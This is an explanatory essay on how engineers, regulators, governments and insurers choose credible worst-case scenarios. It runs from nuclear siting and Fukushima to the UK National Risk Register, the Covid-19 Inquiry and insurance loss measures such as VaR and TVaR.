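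Many of the assumptions were deliberately conservative. By their estimates, assuming a constant leak exaggerates the dose by a factor of 5 to 10, and assuming an unchanging wind exaggerates it by a factor of 2 to 50. About three-quarters of the time, the weather at most sites would disperse the cloud 5 to 1,000 times better than they assumed. If these three factors multiply, the calculated dose is between 50 and 500,000 times too high, so the margin of safety is large, but its size is very uncertain.

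The assumption that the building would stay intact was not conservative, so the "maximum credible" accident in the regulator's own worked example was not the worst possible one. With a leak of 0.1% a day, only about one part in 12,000 of the airborne iodine leaves the building in the first two hours. If the building failed at the start, nearly all of it could escape in that time. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that such a failure would make the consequences "many orders of magnitude" worse. They also gave the possibility of accidents worse than the usual upper limit as one reason for keeping reactors away from population centres.

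### WASH-740: the same accident without the building

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already published figures for a reactor accident in which the building failed. Congress was considering a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and had asked how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in 1957 with the AEC report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. Its abstract gives the subject as "the worst possible reactor accidents" at a typical plant producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the analysts placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city.

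In WASH-740's worst case, the reactor lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The analysts estimated that this could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, and contaminate up to 150,000 square miles. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* calls this a "maximum credible" accident, but it doesn't fit the siting definition, which assumed that the containment building stayed intact.

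The AEC asked experts how likely a major accident was and suggested about one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The public remembered the estimate of 3,400 deaths, though at that rate an accident of that size adds 0.0034 expected deaths a year for each reactor.

Congress asked for an update in 1964, apparently hoping for a less severe estimate. But reactors had grown, and the update put the toll higher, at perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put this figure in context, the AEC commissioned an estimate of the probability of a major accident. One contractor, using limited operating data, concluded that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. If that rate applied to an accident with 3,400 deaths, the expected toll would be nearly seven deaths a year for each reactor, 2,000 times the figure from the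 expert poll. A second estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. AEC staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until 1973, when an anti-nuclear lawyer threatened to sue.

### From one accident to thousands

Engineers also used the term "design-basis accident" for an accident that a plant must withstand without exceeding the limits on radiation outside it. By calling a broken pipe the maximum credible accident, engineers claimed that nothing worse would realistically happen, whereas by calling it a design-basis accident they claimed only that they had designed the plant to withstand it. According to Mounfield, the nuclear industry nevertheless kept using "maximum credible accident" until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

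By 1966, experts reviewing two large new reactors had realised that a molten core might melt through both the reactor vessel and the containment building. The siting calculation had assumed that the building would hold even if the fuel melted. They called the problem the China syndrome, after a joke about how far down the core would go. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that experts could no longer call widespread damage impossible and had to argue instead that it was too improbable to matter.

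The AEC responded by asking for emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. A dispute over "scram" systems, which shut a reactor down quickly, showed the problem with this approach. A typical plant had a fault that required a shutdown, such as a loss of feedwater, every year. General Electric put the chance that the scram would then fail at about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". AEC staff preferred one in 1,000, which implied about one failed shutdown a year across 1,000 reactors.

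The two sides disagreed mainly about common causes of failure, such as an electrical fire that disables several relays at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the scram relays at a reactor in West Germany. A company that wants to call an accident incredible can usually calculate a low enough probability by assuming that failures are independent.

The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 to stop dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones. He drew a line on a graph of release size against probability, so that small releases could be fairly common but large ones had to be very rare. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) put a similar idea into practice in the United States. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to direct the study, which involved nearly 60 experts.

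They combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one such system and works backwards to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. Together, the trees gave a frequency for each chain of events, and the team calculated the consequences separately. The result was a set of triplets of the kind Kaplan and Garrick later used to define risk.

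In May 1973, early in this work, Rasmussen told the AEC to expect a serious core melt about once in a million reactor-years. The 1974 draft study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that means one every 170 years instead of one every 10,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, operator errors and common-cause failures, and much less from the large pipe break that designers had spent years preparing for.

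In Rasmussen's study, the consequences of most core melts looked milder than people had feared. *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, lists the study's worst outcome as 3,300 prompt deaths, 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years and $14 billion in property damage. The number of prompt deaths is almost the same as in WASH-740, but Rasmussen's team also estimated the probability of this outcome, at about one in a billion per reactor-year.

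Critics attacked the study for incomplete data and flawed calculations. They objected especially to the executive summary, which compared the study's very uncertain figures with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. The summary's charts of deaths also left out later cancers. The NRC partly rejected the study in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses behind the accident. An analyst looking only at the maximum credible accident would have had little reason to study a stuck valve.

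American regulators have kept both approaches. Under the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, applicants still analyse design-basis accidents and also use probabilistic methods. Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gives risk assessment a larger role and does not assume any particular reactor technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) confirms that the older routes remain open. Those routes may change too, because K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes an ongoing "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations under a presidential order.

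### The Fukushima tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Four of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 4, stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water around them reached about 14 to 15 metres above sea level. It flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a Chilean earthquake reached at a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. TEPCO based both figures on past events. Historical records showed no great tsunami earthquake directly off Fukushima, so the engineers did not assume one there.

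Also in 2002, the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. It put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO applied this assessment to the plant and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres. TEPCO's managers doubted the assessment, asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study it further, and built no new defences in the meantime. Geologists were also mapping sand that a huge tsunami had carried far inland in 869, and one of them raised this evidence with the regulator's experts in 2009. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre calculation to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

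The four tests give different results for this earthquake. It failed the test of precedent, at least for that stretch of coast, but it had a known mechanism, because the same tectonic plate sinks under Japan along the entire trench. Experts disagreed about it. It clearly passed a numerical test. A 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 a year. Not every such earthquake would produce a 15.7-metre flood, and the assessment might have been wrong. But even a 10% chance that the assessment was right gives a probability of about one in 5,000 a year, twice the British cut-off for natural hazards. TEPCO set the assessment aside because it was in doubt, when it could have multiplied the probability by the chance that the assessment was right.

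TEPCO's defenders reasonably warn against hindsight, because the 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one in the 2002 assessment and the water came over a wider front. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court cleared the state of liability partly because a sea wall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one. But watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have helped against a wide range of floods. Another company had built its Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the epicentre, nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it survived a tsunami of about 13 metres.

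Judges also disagreed about whether the warning was credible. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence in 2019, finding the 2002 assessment too weak to have obliged them to shut the plant down. In 2022, ruling on a shareholder lawsuit, the same court found the assessment reliable enough to justify ordering former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. An appeal court overturned that order in 2025.

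### The worst-case rule in American environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The AEC left Class 9 accidents out of its assessments because it considered them incredible. The Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to explain why, which was one reason the AEC commissioned WASH-1400. The NRC abandoned the exclusion in 1980, after Three Mile Island.

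In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations that required a "worst case analysis" when an agency wanted to go ahead with a decision but lacked essential facts and could not obtain them, or could do so only at exorbitant cost. The agency also had to indicate how probable the worst case was. In 1983, a federal appeals court applied this rule to a proposed deepwater port in Texas and told the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay.

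The regulation encouraged agencies to be frank about what they did not know, but it had no credibility test, so a project's opponents could always think of something worse and complain that the agency had left it out. In 1986 the Council replaced it with a requirement to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, which explicitly included low-probability catastrophes. The analysis had to be supported by credible scientific evidence and could not be based on pure conjecture.

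This standard is close to the mechanism test, and it does not exclude an accident just for being rare. It is harder to meet when a danger is new and unstudied, although the 1978 rule was meant for cases where evidence was missing. An agency could in principle avoid discussing a catastrophe by not looking for evidence of it.

The Supreme Court upheld the removal of the worst-case requirement in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State that opponents feared would harm a large herd of mule deer, and a lower court had demanded a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act had never required one and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for dropping the requirement.

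The Council rescinded all of its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 wording on catastrophes, with effect from 11 April 2025. Agencies now rely on their own procedures and on the Act, which Congress amended in 2023 to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects. There is no longer a government-wide explanation that this phrase includes unlikely catastrophes.

### Khan and Abbasi's procedure for chemical plants

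Chemical engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale when they decide where buildings can safely stand on a site. *Selecting Release Scenarios and Credible Events for Siting Studies and QRAs* (2019), a conference paper, notes that no method for choosing worst-case or maximum credible events is generally accepted, even though a study's results depend heavily on which events are chosen.

Faisal Khan and S. A. Abbasi developed one method for selecting credible worst cases at Pondicherry University in India in the 1990s. They define a credible accident as one that has a probability above one in a million a year and could kill at least one person. The first condition excludes extreme accidents with a negligible probability, and the second excludes frequent minor leaks. The analyst lists the ways each unit of the plant could release its contents, including combinations such as an explosion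 followed by a fire. For each scenario, the analyst estimates how far the heat, blast or toxic gas would reach, what it would damage and how often the scenario would occur. The analyst then selects the most serious scenarios that meet both conditions as maximum credible accidents for detailed study.

The procedure normally produces several scenarios. Khan argued for this in *Use Maximum-Credible Accident Scenarios for Realistic and Reliable Risk Assessment* (CEP Magazine, 2001), because engineers who consider a variety of possible incidents can see which are important and which are most likely. In *Quantitative Assessment of Risk Caused by Domino Accidents in Chemical Process Industries* (2018), Mohanty, Kumar and colleagues apply the same kind of selection to accidents that spread from one unit to another.

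At the port, the leaking hose doesn't meet the harm condition because it kills nobody. The burst valve, the emptied tank and the port fire all meet it. The emptied tank is the maximum credible accident for deaths and the fire is the maximum for financial loss, so the company would have to study both. But because the condition requires at least one death, the fire would no longer count as credible if its only victim had been off work that day, even though it would still be the most expensive accident at the port.

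The selection also depends on what the analyst listed at the start. A release from two tanks at once fails the likelihood condition if the analyst considers only independent failures that happen to coincide. If the analyst also considers an earthquake that could split both tanks, the double release meets the condition and becomes the new maximum credible accident for deaths.

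## The reasonable worst case in national risk planning

Engineers usually choose a credible worst case for one plant at a time. A government has to choose worst cases for floods, epidemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks, and then compare them. If the health department described a typical epidemic and the environment department described the worst flood in a thousand years, the flood would look more urgent only because its scenario was more extreme. British officials try to prevent this by asking every department for the same kind of scenario, which they call the reasonable worst case. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

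UK government departments write these scenarios for the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that national and local planners use to prepare for emergencies. Since 2008 the government has also released a public version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

### Choosing the scenario

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official inquiry into how the country prepared for and handled the pandemic, made some of the classified material public. It published a description of the method from when the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office, ran the process.

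Every risk has an owner, normally the department that deals with the subject day to day. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, owns the pandemic risk. Departments keep longer risk registers and pass on only the risks that meet four criteria. The risk must be a civil emergency in the legal sense or a serious threat to national security. It must be likely enough, and it must do enough damage to be a major challenge for responders. It should also represent a whole type of event, because the Secretariat does not want several scenarios with nearly the same consequences.

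For accidents and natural hazards, "likely enough" generally means evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that the event will happen in the next year. (The document also gives this as 0.00001%, which is one in ten million, so the fraction is the figure to use.) Khan and Abbasi's method for chemical plants counts rarer accidents as credible, with a cut-off of one in a million, but it applies to one plant rather than the whole country. If Britain had a hundred ports like the invented one, and an accident had a one in ten million chance at each, it would just meet the national threshold. The national assessment can therefore include events that the engineers at every site would dismiss.

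To include an attack, the owner needs credible evidence that someone has both the intent and the capability to carry it out, and that the country is vulnerable to it. The test doesn't require a probability, so officials don't have to guess how often an enemy will decide to attack. It also means that accidents and attacks enter the assessment by different routes. Two of the port's tanks bursting independently in the same year, at one in 100 million, would be far too unlikely to include as an accident, but the same double release could be included as an attack if there were credible evidence of a saboteur with explosives and a plan.

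A department that wants to add a risk has to explain why and cite its evidence. A cross-government steering group then asks whether the risk's consequences differ from those of risks already in the assessment, or whether it is much more likely than a listed risk with similar consequences. Risks that don't qualify stay on a separate list for later review.

Once a risk is included, its owner uses intelligence reports, data and historical precedent to write the reasonable worst case, which must be "challenging yet plausible". Owners may consult their department's chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, infrastructure companies and academics. Expert groups on subjects from cyber attacks to human behaviour independently review the risks that affect the most parts of government, and the Secretariat can challenge any scenario.

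The 1-in-100,000 test does not determine how severe the scenario should be. The 2026 register gives its pandemic scenario a 5–25% chance over five years, which is at least 1% a year, or a thousand times the entry threshold. If planners had to choose the worst pandemic that passes the threshold, the health department would presumably have to plan for a far deadlier one, which would be a maximum credible case. Planners choosing a reasonable worst case instead exclude scenarios mainly by judging whether they are "plausible", a term nobody has defined numerically.

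### Scoring and the matrix

The owner then fills in a spreadsheet on the scenario's likelihood and impact. Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Most combine several indicators. Human welfare, for example, covers deaths, casualties and evacuations, and public behaviour includes outrage. Each indicator gets a score from zero to five, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm.

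Two completed assessments are public, in a chapter that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024). One covers a pandemic, and the other covers an outbreak of a new disease that Britain contains. The chapter appears to come from the 2022 assessment, judging by its content.

| Dimension | Pandemic | Contained outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 30 out of 35 | 10 out of 35 |
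| Essential services | 35 out of 45 | 17 out of 45 |
| Economy | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Behaviour | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Security | 13 out of 20 | 5 out of 20 |
| International order | 10 out of 25 | 4 out of 25 |
| Environment | 0 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Total | 103 out of 145 | 48 out of 145 |
| **Final impact score** | **5 (catastrophic)** | **4 (significant)** |

The outbreak earns a third of the points and still scores four out of five, so the final score is not proportional to the total. In the current system, the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive the score, so a zero for the environment does not make a pandemic look milder. But the scale greatly compresses differences. The pandemic scenario scores only one point higher than the outbreak, although its roughly 840,000 deaths are more than 1,600 times as many. The outbreak has up to 2,000 cases,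 a quarter of them fatal, so at most 500 deaths.

Officials then plot the scenario on a matrix of impact against likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that both scales are deliberately non-linear, so that very large differences fit on one chart. In the 2026 register, the boundaries between the likelihood bands are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before. The register gives the chance over five years for non-malicious risks but over two years for malicious ones, because threats from people can change much faster. The last two columns of the table convert the bands to approximate yearly chances, assuming the chance is the same every year.

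| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, non-malicious (five years) | Yearly chance, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 18 | Over 1 in 7 |

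A flood and a terrorist attack with the same likelihood score can therefore differ in yearly chance by a factor of about 2.5, even before accounting for the width of the band. The lowest band is by far the widest. If the 1-in-100,000 test still applies, that band runs from about 0.005% to 0.2% over five years, a factor of 40. The matrix is good enough for sorting risks into broad groups, but multiplying its two scores does not give expected harm.

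In the method the Inquiry published, a risk's position on the matrix helps officials decide what kind of plan it needs. Risks in the red zone probably need a plan of their own. For limited and moderate risks, officials plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts or large numbers of casualties. Officials use judgement to decide how to plan for severe but unlikely risks.

The 2026 register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. They include river flooding that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The government counts artificial intelligence among the slow-moving "chronic" risks, which it assesses by a separate method.

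### What the likelihood refers to

A detailed scenario will almost certainly never happen exactly as written, as the Royal Academy of Engineering points out in *Building resilience*, a report based on its review of the 2019 method. To be meaningful, the likelihood score therefore has to cover a broader range of events. The most useful choice would be the chance of an event at least as bad as the scenario, which is the height of an exceedance curve at the scenario's severity.

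Officials have not always matched the probability to the scenario. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his briefing papers gave the yearly chance of a pandemic as 3%, because there had been three in the 20th century, and the impact of the reasonable worst case as 750,000 deaths. The 3% is the chance of any pandemic, but 750,000 deaths would take a very bad one. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. The worst of the three pandemics, the influenza of 1918–19, killed about 228,000 people in Britain, when the population was about two-thirds of today's, and the other two killed far fewer. If one pandemic in ten were as bad as the scenario, the scenario would contribute 2,250 expected deaths a year.

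### Swine flu in 2009

The 2009 swine flu pandemic, caused by a new strain of H1N1 influenza, allowed Britain to compare a reasonable worst case with what happened. In July 2009 the government published planning assumptions with a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. It cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who led the official review of the response, reported 457 deaths. Taken as a forecast, the July figure was about 140 times too high.

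A reasonable worst case should be too high most of the time, though, because it is not meant as a forecast. One mild pandemic is therefore weak evidence that 65,000 was an unreasonable number to plan for in July. The rapid revisions are more informative, because they show that the worst case officials considered plausible fell by a factor of 65 in about three months as data arrived. Early in an outbreak, doctors see the sickest patients and miss many mild infections, so the death rate is very uncertain and the plausible worst case is far worse than the likely outcome. A single number published in July could not show how much of it came from uncertainty about the virus rather than from the virus itself.

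According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), Hine had a related worry that people would read reasonable worst cases as predictions instead of as one scenario to plan against. The Inquiry agreed, and suggested that officials set out several scenarios, "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". The more severe scenarios matter because a planner who sees only one figure may also treat it as a ceiling.

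### Covid-19 and the missing scenario

Before Covid-19, the national assessments contained only two reasonable worst cases for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, with 750,000 deaths in the 2014 and 2016 assessments and 820,000 in 2019. The second was an outbreak of some other new disease, which officials based on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003. This scenario had 200 deaths in the 2014 and 2019 assessments and between 101 and 1,000 in 2016.

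No scenario fell between the small one and the large one. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain by the end of 2023, even with lockdowns and vaccines. It was caused by a coronavirus, as in the small scenario, but it spread around the world, as in the large one.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had assumed influenza would represent all pandemics well enough. The rule against listing several scenarios with similar consequences encourages this kind of assumption. The rule is sensible if similar consequences call for similar preparations. A flu pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic both fill hospitals and keep people off work, so they score similarly on an impact scale, but antiviral drugs for flu don't work against a coronavirus. The health department also used SARS as its only model for other diseases, which implied that no disease except flu would spread easily enough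 to cause a pandemic.

The Inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had appeared in recent years. It called leaving out such a pandemic "a fundamental error" and rejected the claim by some witnesses and government departments that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The scenario also met the tests of credibility that engineers use, since it had a near precedent and a known mechanism. The Inquiry did not blame officials for ranking flu highest. Experts across the Western world had advised that flu was the greatest threat of this kind, and the Inquiry still considers it so.

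A second problem was that the influenza scenario was "unmitigated", meaning that it left out the effect of any response. Engineers also ignore safeguards when they rate severity, but they then study each one to estimate the likelihood. British officials mostly skipped this step. They planned to cope with the illness and deaths and gave little thought to preventing them through testing, contact tracing and isolation. Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". John Edmunds, a professor of infectious disease modelling, attributed it to the unmitigated scenario. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed but thought it was also sensible to plan for when everything else has failed.

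The 2019 scenario for other diseases, by contrast, assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Assuming that safeguards worked in one scenario but failed in the other undermined the comparison that reasonable worst cases were supposed to make possible. The scenarios also left out the case that happened, a non-flu disease that basic contact tracing did not contain.

The assessments also treated emergencies mostly one at a time. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the Secretariat in July 2019 that the method did not deal well enough with risks that amplify one another. The response to an emergency can also cause harm. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown accounted for part of a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that nobody had done a full risk assessment of such measures. The Inquiry also criticised the assessments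 for paying too little attention to people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health, and for being too loosely connected to the plans they were meant to inform.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the best defence of the old system. She told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, so the aim was to build capabilities and adapt them quickly. Her team lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. This is a good argument against having dozens of scenarios, but a weaker one against adding a third scenario. The 2022 assessment replaced influenza with a pandemic of no particular disease or route of transmission, and listed a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection as variations. In the new scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, the same proportions as in the flu scenario.

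The Inquiry recommended replacing single reasonable worst cases with a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. It also wanted officials to consider prevention, combined emergencies, long-term risks, vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity to respond. Canada's federal method, described in Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, already includes one of these elements. Canadian officials also write scenarios and estimate their probability and severity, but they finish by identifying ways to control or treat the risk and planning the capabilities needed. This last step makes it harder for them to stop once they have scored the harm, although it does not by itself ensure that they have chosen the right scenarios.

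### Likelihood or preparedness

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, a House of Lords committee criticised the assessment as centralised and opaque and its two-year horizon as too short. It wanted the government to build general resilience instead of concentrating on separate risks, and proposed a new resilience office under a chief risk officer. The government has since lengthened the horizon to five years for non-malicious risks and published more detail in the public register. It did not create the proposed office, but it reorganised the Cabinet Office teams that handle emergencies and appointed a Head of Resilience.

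By then the Royal Academy of Engineering had completed the review that the Secretariat commissioned in January 2021. The Academy also recommends using several scenarios for each major risk and questioning the assumption that preparing for a severe version will cover the milder ones. Its more radical proposal is to take likelihood off the matrix. Planners would instead plot each risk's impact against their preparedness, and set priorities by how much work remained. Likelihood would be a secondary consideration, most useful for frequent events with good historical data. The Academy tried out the approach on a flood scenario with a group that included staff from the environment ministry and the Environment Agency.

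The argument for this is that likelihood estimates for rare events are poor. For extreme rainfall they can be uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which makes a likelihood score almost meaningless. Too much attention to likelihood can also delay action. Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, told the Covid Inquiry that ministers and officials were slow to act early in 2020 because they focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*).

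But likelihood is hard to remove entirely. The Academy would apply its method to risks with a "non-zero" chance of occurring, and almost anything physically possible has one. Officials would still have to decide which risks to include, and that decision would be a judgement about likelihood. They would also need a way to choose between two equally harmful emergencies for which the country was equally unprepared, if one was a hundred times more likely. The Academy's proposal works best as a second chart. The existing chart would show which risks are serious, and the new one would show where extra work would help most.

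In its January 2025 reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) accepted that planners should not rely on a single reasonable worst case. It said departments already had to generate several scenarios when assessing impact, and promised to make these variations more prominent and to pilot the Academy's preparedness approach by 2026. However, it kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark" for capabilities that can be used in any emergency. The July 2026 register still plots each risk by impact and likelihood. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025), which covers health threats in more detail, also uses a reasonable worst case for each risk.

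The government's position is reasonable for capabilities that depend mainly on the number of victims, such as hospital beds and mortuary space. It is much less convincing for capabilities that depend on how the harm spreads. The health department has begun writing separate response plans for diseases that spread through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by contact, and through carriers such as insects. Even diseases that spread by the same route can need different plans. In the contained outbreak that scored four out of five, people show visible symptoms before or as soon as they become infectious, which helps officials find and isolate them. People with Covid-19 often spread it before they felt ill. Changing that one assumption in the scenario, while keeping the number of deaths the same, could mean that planners need mass testing instead of temperature checks at airports.

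## Economic worst cases in insurance, finance and macroeconomic analysis

British planners treat the economy as one of seven kinds of harm, while insurers, banks and economists usually define the worst case as the scenario with the largest financial loss. At the invented port, that scenario was the fire that killed one worker and closed the harbour for months. It cost two and a half times as much as the emptied tank that killed 500 people.

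### Why the costliest disaster may not be the largest

A smaller earthquake can cost more than a larger one. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince, Haiti. Estimates of the dead range from about 100,000 to more than 300,000, and the earthquake caused roughly $8 billion in damage. In February 2011, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Christchurch, New Zealand. It released about a sixteenth as much energy and killed 185 people, but it cost at least $15 billion.

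The Christchurch earthquake cost more than the Haitian one mainly because the city had far more expensive buildings and infrastructure, and the fault was shallow and very close to the city centre. The ranking reverses when analysts measure cost as a share of the economy, since Haiti lost more than a year of national output and New Zealand lost roughly a tenth of a year's output.

Insurers would rank them by a third measure, the part of the loss that is insured. Insurance covered most of the damage in Christchurch and very little of it in Haiti. Coverage could also differ between accidents at the port. Suppose replacing the burnt equipment costs $100 million, and the other $900 million is trade lost while the harbour is shut. If the port's insurer covers the equipment but not the lost trade, it pays $100 million for the fire. If it also covers all $400 million of damage from the emptied tank,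 the tank is the insurer's worst case, even though the fire is still the worst case for the company.

Insurers call lost trade "business interruption". A company can suffer it without being damaged itself, when a supplier or a port stops working. *Cambridge System Shock Risk Framework* (Coburn, Ralph and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of floods in Thailand that caused losses for American businesses whose supply chains ran through the flooded area. A physically modest event can therefore be very expensive if it hits something many companies depend on.

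Correlated claims increase an insurer's worst-case losses. House fires in different cities average out from year to year, but a hurricane damages thousands of houses on the same day. Insurers have traditionally treated property, shipping, aviation, life and other lines of business as broadly independent. Coburn and colleagues warn that some catastrophes cause losses in several lines at once and may even cause a financial crisis, which cuts the value of the investments that an insurer would sell to pay its claims.

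The last factor is speed of recovery. Kelly (2015), in *Catastronomics*, a set of slides from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, assumes that a city with very strong institutions and infrastructure recovers from a large shock in three years, and that a very weak one takes eight. If two such cities each produce $100 billion a year, lose a tenth of their output overnight and then recover at a steady rate, the strong city loses $15 billion in total and the weak one $40 billion.

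### How insurers measure a bad year

Insurers use several measures of loss, and some of the names mean different things in different offices.

The *average annual loss* is the expected yearly loss, which was $1.21 million at the port. An insurer needs this figure to set a premium, because charging less would lose money over time.

The *maximum foreseeable loss* comes from fire insurance and resembles a technical worst case. An engineer estimating this loss assumes that the sprinklers and alarms fail and that the fire brigade cannot help, so the fire burns until it runs out of fuel or reaches a wall or gap that can stop it.

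*Probable maximum loss* has two meanings. Fire underwriters often use it for the loss from a serious fire when at least some safeguards work, which makes it smaller than the maximum foreseeable loss. People who model storms and earthquakes use it for the loss at a chosen return period. They often count only the largest single-event loss in each year, so the total loss in a year with two bad storms may be much higher.

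*Value at risk*, or VaR, is also a loss at a chosen probability, but insurers normally apply it to everything they could lose in a year, including on investments. At a 99.5% confidence level, it is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. At the port, the 99.5% VaR is the 1-in-200-year loss of $20 million.

*Tail value at risk*, or TVaR, is the average loss in the years beyond that point. For the port, these are the worst 0.5% of years, which include every year with a port fire or an emptied tank and enough burst-valve years to make up the rest.

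| Part of the worst 0.5% of years | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port fire | 0.09% | $1,000m | $0.90m |
| Emptied tank | 0.01% | $400m | $0.04m |
| Burst valve (part of its 0.9%) | 0.40% | $20m | $0.08m |
| Total | 0.50% | | $1.02m |

TVaR = $1.02 million ÷ 0.005 = $204 million

The TVaR is ten times the VaR. If the port fire cost $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the VaR would still be $20 million, while the TVaR would rise to $924 million. VaR depends only on where the cut-off falls, so it is a poor guide to heavy-tailed losses.

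VaR can also mislead an insurer about diversification, because the VaR of a combined portfolio can be larger than the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose one insurer covers ten identical, independent ports, each with a VaR of $20 million. The separate VaRs add up to $200 million, but the VaR of the ten ports together is at least $1 billion, because the chance that at least one port has a fire is about 0.9% a year, which is above the 0.5% cut-off. TVaR avoids this problem, because the TVaR of a combined portfolio is never larger than the sum of the separate TVaRs. However, to calculate TVaR the analyst has to estimate the whole tail, where there is least data.

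### Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. Its managers worry that many syndicates might insure against the same event without knowing it. They therefore require each syndicate to estimate how much it would lose in a set of scenarios. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* divides these scenarios into three groups.

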